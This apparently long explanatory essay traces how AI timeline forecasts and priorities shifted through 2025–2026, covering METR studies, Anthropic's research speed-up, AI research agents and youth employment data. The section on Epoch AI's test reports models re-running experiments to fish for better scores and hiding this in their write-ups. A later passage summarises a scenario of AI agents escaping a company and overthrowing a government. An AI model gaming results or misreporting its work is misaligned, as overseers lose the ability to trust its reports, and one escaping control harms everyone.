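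The difference between contractors and maintainers may explain much of why this trial seems to contradict the time-horizon chart. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a two-hour task in the trial might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far longer than the tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do at the time.

METR (2025) worried that people would read the trial as showing that AI was useless. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might speed up work on newer or less familiar projects, and that later models might help even the programmers in the trial. One participant wrote that they had kept large, open-ended projects on which AI might have saved more time out of the trial (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*).

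In August 2025, METR began a second study of how AI affects programmers' speed, recruiting 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, for more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time taken by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Selection was a much bigger problem than in the first study. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason.

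METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, so by early 2026 the trial was weak evidence against AI speeding up software work. Its finding about self-reports still held. In a later survey, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group it studied, and it suspects this was because they remembered the trial. If so, the trial had changed how researchers who measure AI's dangers judged its usefulness.

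### A gold medal

In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, to predict this and many other events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a gold medal by 2025 a 2.3 per cent chance, while specialists had given it 8.6 per cent.

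Superforecasters and specialists had also both underestimated progress on three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the medal question and these three, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent. Specialists were less wrong, but still gave it only 24.6 per cent. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now lean towards the specialists on AI progress, by odds of nearly four to one if judging by the medal question alone.

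People who worry about AI were about as accurate as the other group over all 38 questions with known answers, which covered subjects such as climate and weapons as well as AI. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was. The institute asked for these forecasts in 2022, so they can't show whether the medal later changed anyone's priorities.

In November 2026, Williams cited the medal as one reason to take predictions of superintelligence seriously. He also cited a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team, which described the following five years of AI surprisingly well. Williams credited the other side's record on capability but remained broadly sceptical about how quickly AI will transform the world.

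Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in that 2021 scenario "eerily accurate". But they say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them. For anyone using his record to choose a priority, it is a much better reason to trust his forecasts of when AI will be able to do something than his forecasts of what people and institutions will do about it.

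### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after people had spent more than two years imagining a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many users were bored or annoyed. Read's *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)* quotes a popular Reddit post whose writer was now "a lot less concerned" about superintelligence. The poster's worry changed along with the forecast, but we can't know what the poster did as a result.

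Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, took the muted reaction to GPT-5 as evidence against forecasts that simply extend past trends. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, argued that companies had stopped getting large gains from bigger training runs and were now tuning existing models. He thought benchmark scores were still rising but practical ability was no longer improving in large jumps.

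Others thought this was a mistake about timing. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5*, said that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI had released o3 only four months before GPT-5, so users compared the new model with one that already had much of the improvement. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* adds that the first models able to follow instructions opened up a new range of uses, and later models have fewer new uses to open up. A launch can therefore disappoint users even when progress is steady.

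Greenblatt explained his change of mind more carefully in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Full automation of AI research by | His estimate in January 2025 | In August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Greenblatt made these cuts even though progress sped up in 2025. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But he had thought they might grow much faster still, perhaps reaching eight hours by August. He lowered his estimate because this plausible burst of progress hadn't happened, and he told a reader in a reply that GPT-5 was only a small part of the reason.

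In arguing for the later date, he expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would bring 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, an outcome he gave roughly a 25 per cent chance. He thought automating the engineering side of AI research would then take about two more years, and automating the rest another three to 18 months. Automation before 2028 would therefore probably need a breakthrough.

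His one reason to move the other way was that progress had stayed on or above trend, which made him more confident that it would last. This is probably why his estimate for 2033 barely changed.

The effect on priorities depends on the project. By Greenblatt's estimates, work that is useful only if automation arrives before 2029 lost 40 per cent of its expected value, because the chance of that fell from 25 per cent to 15 per cent. Work that is useful if automation arrives before 2033 lost only 10 per cent. After such an update, a funder might reasonably drop a few rushed projects and keep supporting the same field.

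### The wrong reason to change sides

Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 came out. They found this strange, and in September they wrote that anyone persuaded by the release might have misunderstood the argument. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so their argument had never depended on progress stalling. For the same reason, they said, a sudden breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

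They also read GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI was concentrating on products. GPT-5 chose automatically when to use a slower "thinking" model, which hardly any ChatGPT users had been doing by hand. Use of those models rose dramatically, so by that standard the release was a success. They questioned how good a person's evidence had been if one product launch could change that person's view of AI's whole future.

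This is consistent, and more candid than accepting the new supporters. It also makes their view harder to test, because neither good nor bad news about models counts against it. Their view should depend instead on whether hospitals, banks and government offices change quickly once AI can do their work. They accept that this needs better measurement and plan to turn their own tests of AI agents into an early-warning system.

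Someone who put capability risk first because they expected a leap in 2025 could still have good reason to reconsider after GPT-5. But a disappointing model would only weaken the case for prioritising capability risk. To put institutional risk first, they would also need a separate reason to think that work on institutions does more good.

### Later dates, and another reversal

By November, the *AI 2027* team had also moved their dates. Asterisk reports the year by which each of three members thought strong AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

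| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

Within seven months, the forecast dates had moved two to four years later. The three forecasters attributed this partly to events and partly to improvements in their model, so not all of the shift was a response to AI progress in 2025. They still put alignment first, because they feared the same danger at a later date, and even Lifland's date of 2035 left little time for a problem that nobody knew how to solve.

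Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also sceptical that autumn. In an interview with Patel that Simon Willison discusses in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that the promised "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. He used "agent" to mean something one could treat like an employee or an intern, and said no existing model came close.

Patel still held much the same view in December. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he expected companies to announce some early form of learning on the job in 2026, but thought that matching humans at it might take another five to ten years. He also pointed to the money companies were spending to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, and argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves. This is some evidence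 for his view, but a company might pay for the training anyway if it brought in customers a year sooner.

He had also become clearer about takeoff. He thought the ability would probably arrive in stages, so he didn't expect the first company that made progress on it to pull far ahead of its rivals. Someone who agreed could keep the same date for AGI and worry less about one company, or one person, controlling everything.

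Karpathy changed his forecast within about two months, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. In October he called AI agents "slop", but by December he was describing them as "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. Wiblin also recorded a video for 80,000 Hours explaining why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates by the time he published it.

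## AI speeding up AI research in 2026, and the forecasts it changed

The shift back towards earlier forecast dates began with AI that writes software. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that by December the best model would have a 50 per cent time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored about five hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

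The likely range for that score was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often estimated how long a person would take instead of timing someone. The best-known measure of AI progress could still show that models were improving quickly, but it was becoming unreliable for measuring the rate of improvement.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the forecast date of the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cut their estimate of how long time horizons take to double from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need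 from three years to one. At his doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

By August the group had a method that didn't depend on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assumed that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

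months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂(gain needed / gain today)

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2 and the uplift needed for the Automated Coder at 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the Automated Coder would arrive after 21 months, in May 2028.

But the current uplift was uncertain. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an April survey, while METR's second trial with outside programmers had found between 1.04 and 1.2. The formula gives a date of September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and spring 2029 for an uplift of 1.2. Output figures don't resolve the uncertainty either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produced per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

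Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said in advance that evidence of a fourfold productivity uplift from AI would radically shorten its author's timelines. The uplift is fourfold if Anthropic would be no better or worse off giving up AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours' work in every hour. In April, the author thought such a large uplift was very unlikely.

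### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data.

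Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column of the table converts each result into months of progress at the earlier pace.

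| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Old-pace progress in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| 95 per cent interval | 1.5–2.8 times | 18–34 months |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times | 13–35 months |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 months |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the Anthropic-only figure could be the better guide. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

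People outside Anthropic could easily have missed the steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with no lasting change in the trend. The steeper trend became visible when unreleased models were included.

METR guessed that AI was causing most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the lower figure of 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3, the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

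Readers can't check the guess about AI's share. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

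Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, METR had no record of promoting AI's usefulness, since its best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down.

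The published numbers are decent evidence of a speed-up and weaker evidence of its cause. A reader who trusts METR should give the 80 per cent figure some weight, but it is a guess, and the people who made it call it substantially uncertain.

The episode also matters to people who worry most about institutional risk. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and in November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A private company was therefore judging whether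 it had met its own threshold, using evidence it could keep from the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the doubling the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, because AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast to produce it.

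Cotra starts with the two sources of progress, more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies 5 units of progress a year. If total progress doubles to 20 units while computing power still supplies 5, algorithms must supply 15, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She widens the estimate to between 2 and 3 times because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it AI causes.

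Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and chips for experiments. In the simple model she uses, the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, making new ones harder to find. Cotra therefore raises her estimate for today to about 10, after several months at the higher pace. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

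A tenfold speedup would be as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passed outside. That is a bigger gain than giving every researcher nine assistants, because the assistants would get in each other's way. If the figure is right, the speedup easily passes the test in Redwood Research's April post.

The weak point is the assumption about chips. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but thinks growth in the compute used for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. In Cotra's formula, four times as many experiment chips would double the pace with no extra labour. METR presumably considered evidence on this when it guessed 80 per cent, but Anthropic redacted the details an outsider would need to check.

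### Left alone, the models failed

In October, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test of whether models could invent a training method by themselves. Owen and Bye chose a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on that method, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each model had to come up with ideas, implement them and run the experiments.

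On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and Sol seemed to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until luck produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A company using models like these for research would have to check everything they claimed.

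Newer models still couldn't match the human method, even though their training data probably described it. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it without disclosing where the idea came from, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. So a shortage of ideas was only part of the problem. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they thought progress had been exceptionally fast.

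In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents even less guidance. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

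The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those of the human researchers, but tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

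The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, co-wrote the study. But failures such as exceeding the page limit look too basic for bias to explain.

### How both findings can hold

METR measured a company in which people choose the direction and AI does a growing share of the work. The other tests measured AI doing a whole project alone. AI could do poorly on those tests and still make researchers much faster.

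Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 are engineering and 20 are deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast and does nothing for the rest, the project takes 28 hours, so the researcher is about 3.6 times as productive. An agent working alone would still fail, because it couldn't competently do the other 20 hours of work.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic also has unreleased models and far more chips than Epoch AI could give an agent.

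The explanation works less well for an uplift of 10. For 100 hours of work to shrink to 10, the parts AI can't help with must take at most 10 hours, even if AI does all the engineering instantly. Either AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers with judgement, or faster engineering must be replacing some of that judgement, for example by letting a researcher try ten versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. Trying ten versions takes chips, which is another reason to want the redacted figures.

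On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a capability update that tested both sides of this division. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks where a program could check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

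Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest public models, lead Epoch AI's capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, but none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics shows what AI can do when its work is easy to check. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Earlier that year, AI had solved another of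 the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward.

Poor feedback is a more likely reason that AI fails at open-ended research than an inability to have original ideas, which is hard to argue after this. Lean immediately rejects a false step in a proof, so a model can't pass by luck. Training experiments are slow and noisy, and Epoch AI's models exploited the noise. It may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

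AI research falls between these extremes, because a company can score many improvements automatically, but not all. A forum post in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this could matter. The post separates two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can test fairly quickly. The other is telling whether a better score means a better model in real use, which is much harder to test.

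In the model, if AI improves as fast at judging real use as it does in the rest of the research loop, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027. If it improves only a sixth as fast at judging real use, which is an assumed rate, the date moves to February 2029. Even this severe bottleneck adds only 20 months, because the faster parts of the loop keep compounding. Progress would take the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect only if the bottleneck hardly improved at all.

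### What the METR report did to forecasts

The AI Futures Project published a new forecast within a week of the METR assessment, which Lifland and colleagues named as the biggest single reason for the change. The table shows how the medians of two of the project's forecasters moved during the year. The milestone in the last row is harder because a superhuman AI researcher has to replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers.

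| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Lifland changed his forecast much more than Kokotajlo did. In August he thought even an Automated Coder would probably take until 2030. The group had also estimated that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November it thought the world was five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI was speeding up progress.

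The size of this revision is a reason to be a little suspicious of the model behind it. In August, Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive the group had, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. When something that unlikely seems to happen, the model or the measurement may be wrong. The group looked for faults in the model and reached no strong conclusions.

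The extrapolation is also sensitive to how recently the speed-up began. Lifland and colleagues tried assuming that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May. The gain would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, progress would be ten times as fast by about November 2027. If the May figure were 1.4 instead, the gain would be doubling every 7.4 months, and progress would reach that speed in early 2029. METR's estimates are far too uncertain to determine which May figure is more accurate.

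The new forecast led the group to call for an industry-wide pause, but the group's priority was already to slow AI down. By August, when Lifland's forecast dates were still years later, it had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for an international agreement. After the new forecast, the group thought the slowdown had to happen almost immediately.

Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast. In 2025, he thought AI might take until 2032 to learn a job as a person does. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Patel already thought it sensible to prepare for misaligned superintelligence before he moved his forecast earlier.

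Cotra's job didn't change either, since she was already working on measuring dangerous capabilities. She underestimated AI progress twice in one year, first on coding and then on the speed of research, which gives her reason to distrust her slower forecasts. That doesn't make the fastest extrapolation right, and she calls the idea of superintelligence within a year naive.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano's revision is the most striking because he made the field's best-known argument for a slow takeoff. In 2018 he expected slightly worse versions of AGI to transform the economy before AGI arrived. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

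*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario in which a group of AI agents inside a company takes control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and eventually overthrow the US government. The Hugging Face break-in would look like a small early version of this. Häggström has also shortened his timelines and now thinks enormous changes may be months away.

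If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and then doubled world output within a year, with no four-year doubling first, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test. He was right that weaker systems would come first and cause trouble. But it now looks doubtful that they will transform the economy before stronger systems arrive, which would give institutions time to adapt.

Christiano's priority hasn't changed, because he was already working on alignment. He led that work at OpenAI, where he invented training models on human feedback. He recently joined the company's board, but gave the interview as a private citizen. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the technology midway through an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its models going wrong would no longer feel able to stop.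 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies go ahead as fast as they can.

Much of this advice concerns careless organisations. Christiano fears superhuman AI, but the reason he gives for pausing now is that companies have poor security and are racing each other. A person more worried about institutional risk could support the same pause, and would probably want someone other than the companies to decide when it ends.

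### Right about the direction, perhaps wrong about the speed

These revisions are a poor test of whether forecasts determine priorities. Most people who made the largest revisions already prioritised capability risk, so earlier dates could only strengthen that priority. Sceptics provide a better test because the same evidence could have changed their priorities.

Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position within weeks. The main objection is that the findings concern the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines usually expect the delay to come later, when an AI that is superhuman at AI research still lacks the data to become superhuman at everything else. The faster rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores is no reason for someone who held that view in October to abandon it. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck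 plausible but is not sure of it.

Williams divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce AI far beyond humans, and that such AI will transform the world very soon after it arrives. He accepts that the evidence for rapid progress is strong. METR's time horizons have doubled every three or four months since 2024, and he thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. But he remains sceptical of the three claims taken together, partly because they predict the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years, and such predictions are usually wrong.

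He expects AI research to accelerate less, superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, and society to change more slowly than people like Christiano think, though he doesn't dispute the direction of change. He admits that none of the arguments for slower change is decisive, so he thinks the chance that the other side is right should weigh heavily in society's decisions.

So Williams takes superhuman AI seriously but has not adopted a short timeline. If he is right that only the speed is in doubt, much of the work on controlling superhuman AI would still be useful, even if it was done earlier than necessary. The exceptions are measures that do harm before superhuman AI arrives, which might include an industry-wide pause. A sceptic could reasonably fund more alignment research and better security at AI companies this year, and still want stronger evidence than a heavily redacted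 report before supporting a pause.

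## Adoption, jobs and government response as evidence on gradual diffusion

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations absorb new technology slowly, jobs, output and working practices outside AI companies should change well after AI's abilities do. So far that is roughly what has happened. Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and in the same month the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

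Furman explains in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the huge investment boom adds so little to US GDP because most of the money goes on imports, and GDP counts only domestic production. In a hypothetical case, if a company spends $100 on a data centre and $70 of that buys foreign equipment, US output rises by about $30. Including the stock market boom that accompanied the investment brings Furman's total to about 0.6 per cent.

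Both effects come from investment in AI, so they are weak evidence of what AI does once it is in use. Productivity would be a better guide, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, needs economic growth of about 19 per cent a year for four years. GDP can miss real changes, though. When a doctor gets good advice from a free chatbot, for example, that advice adds almost nothing to GDP.

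### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any one time. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by how easily language models could do their tasks, then compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

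| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Up about 6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Up about 4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | Down about 11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | Up about 10% |

The study's headline figure is a 19 per cent employment gap between young workers in exposed jobs and those in less exposed jobs, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. If both groups had started with 100 people, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110. Employment in the exposed group therefore fell by 11 per cent, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. There is no similar gap among experienced workers.

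The gap has opened mostly because firms are hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that more young people are leaving. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and is flat or rising where they use it more as an assistant.

Some of this fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that unwritten knowledge would slow AI down. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

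It is much less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find it when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work and higher interest rates, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. The education result is hard to interpret because, if AI is good at what people learn at university, adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

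*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which summarises the new results, adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the model is set up. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already called the AI diagnosis flawed when an earlier version of the study reported a 16 per cent decline. The Stanford policy institute SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is rather early, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

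French data point the same way. *Generative AI*, a paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. It also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that firms that used AI intensively had about as many staff as other firms.

Hiring can fall without reducing total employment if fewer people also leave their jobs. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100. If it now hires 80 and loses 80, it still has 1,000 employees, but 20 fewer people get jobs there each year. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent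 drop in junior hiring for office jobs. Its headline, "remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI" in English, fits poorly with a study in which fewer contracts ended.

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment in Canada, by contrast, had generally grown regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A newer study from the agency looked at young people, and MoneySense reported its main finding under the title *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In November, Head Topics reported that, according to the study, youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI can't easily explain the decline in those jobs, so something else must have been reducing hiring, although AI could still have made the decline worse in some occupations.

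Employers who invest in AI have not started shrinking either. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, surveyed about 5,300 firms and found that those planning to invest in AI expected to hire more people than those with no such plans. Growing firms are likely to invest and hire anyway, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

AI may have made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not yet caused mass unemployment anywhere with good data. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, and so would most people who expect superintelligence in 2028, because few of them thought AI would replace most workers by mid-2026.

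### Using AI and reorganising around it

AI use has spread very quickly. Besides the 76 per cent of doctors who had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the AI Futures Project cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year and 51 per cent of government employees used it at least several times a week. The project expects the boldest adopters to determine how fast AI spreads.

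Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The study they cite estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI.

The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This is a good argument about influence, but it is less convincing about economic output, which depends on how much work AI speeds up. The figures are also from 2024, and usage has probably risen a lot since.

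The results of more recent surveys depend heavily on what they ask. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9 per cent of Canadian workers used generative AI for work in the year before March 2026. The share was 65.6 per cent in professional and scientific services and 16.3 per cent in hotels and restaurants. But Wyonch (2026) puts the share of Canadian businesses using AI at 19 per cent.

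Some workers presumably use chatbots that their employers haven't adopted. The two figures could differ even without such use, because the business figure counts a café and a bank equally, and large employers may be more likely to use AI. The business figure was 12 per cent a year earlier and 6 per cent the year before that. Wyonch sees this as steady growth without rapid acceleration, but it could equally be described as tripling in two years. Many technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so three early figures can't show when AI will reach most firms.

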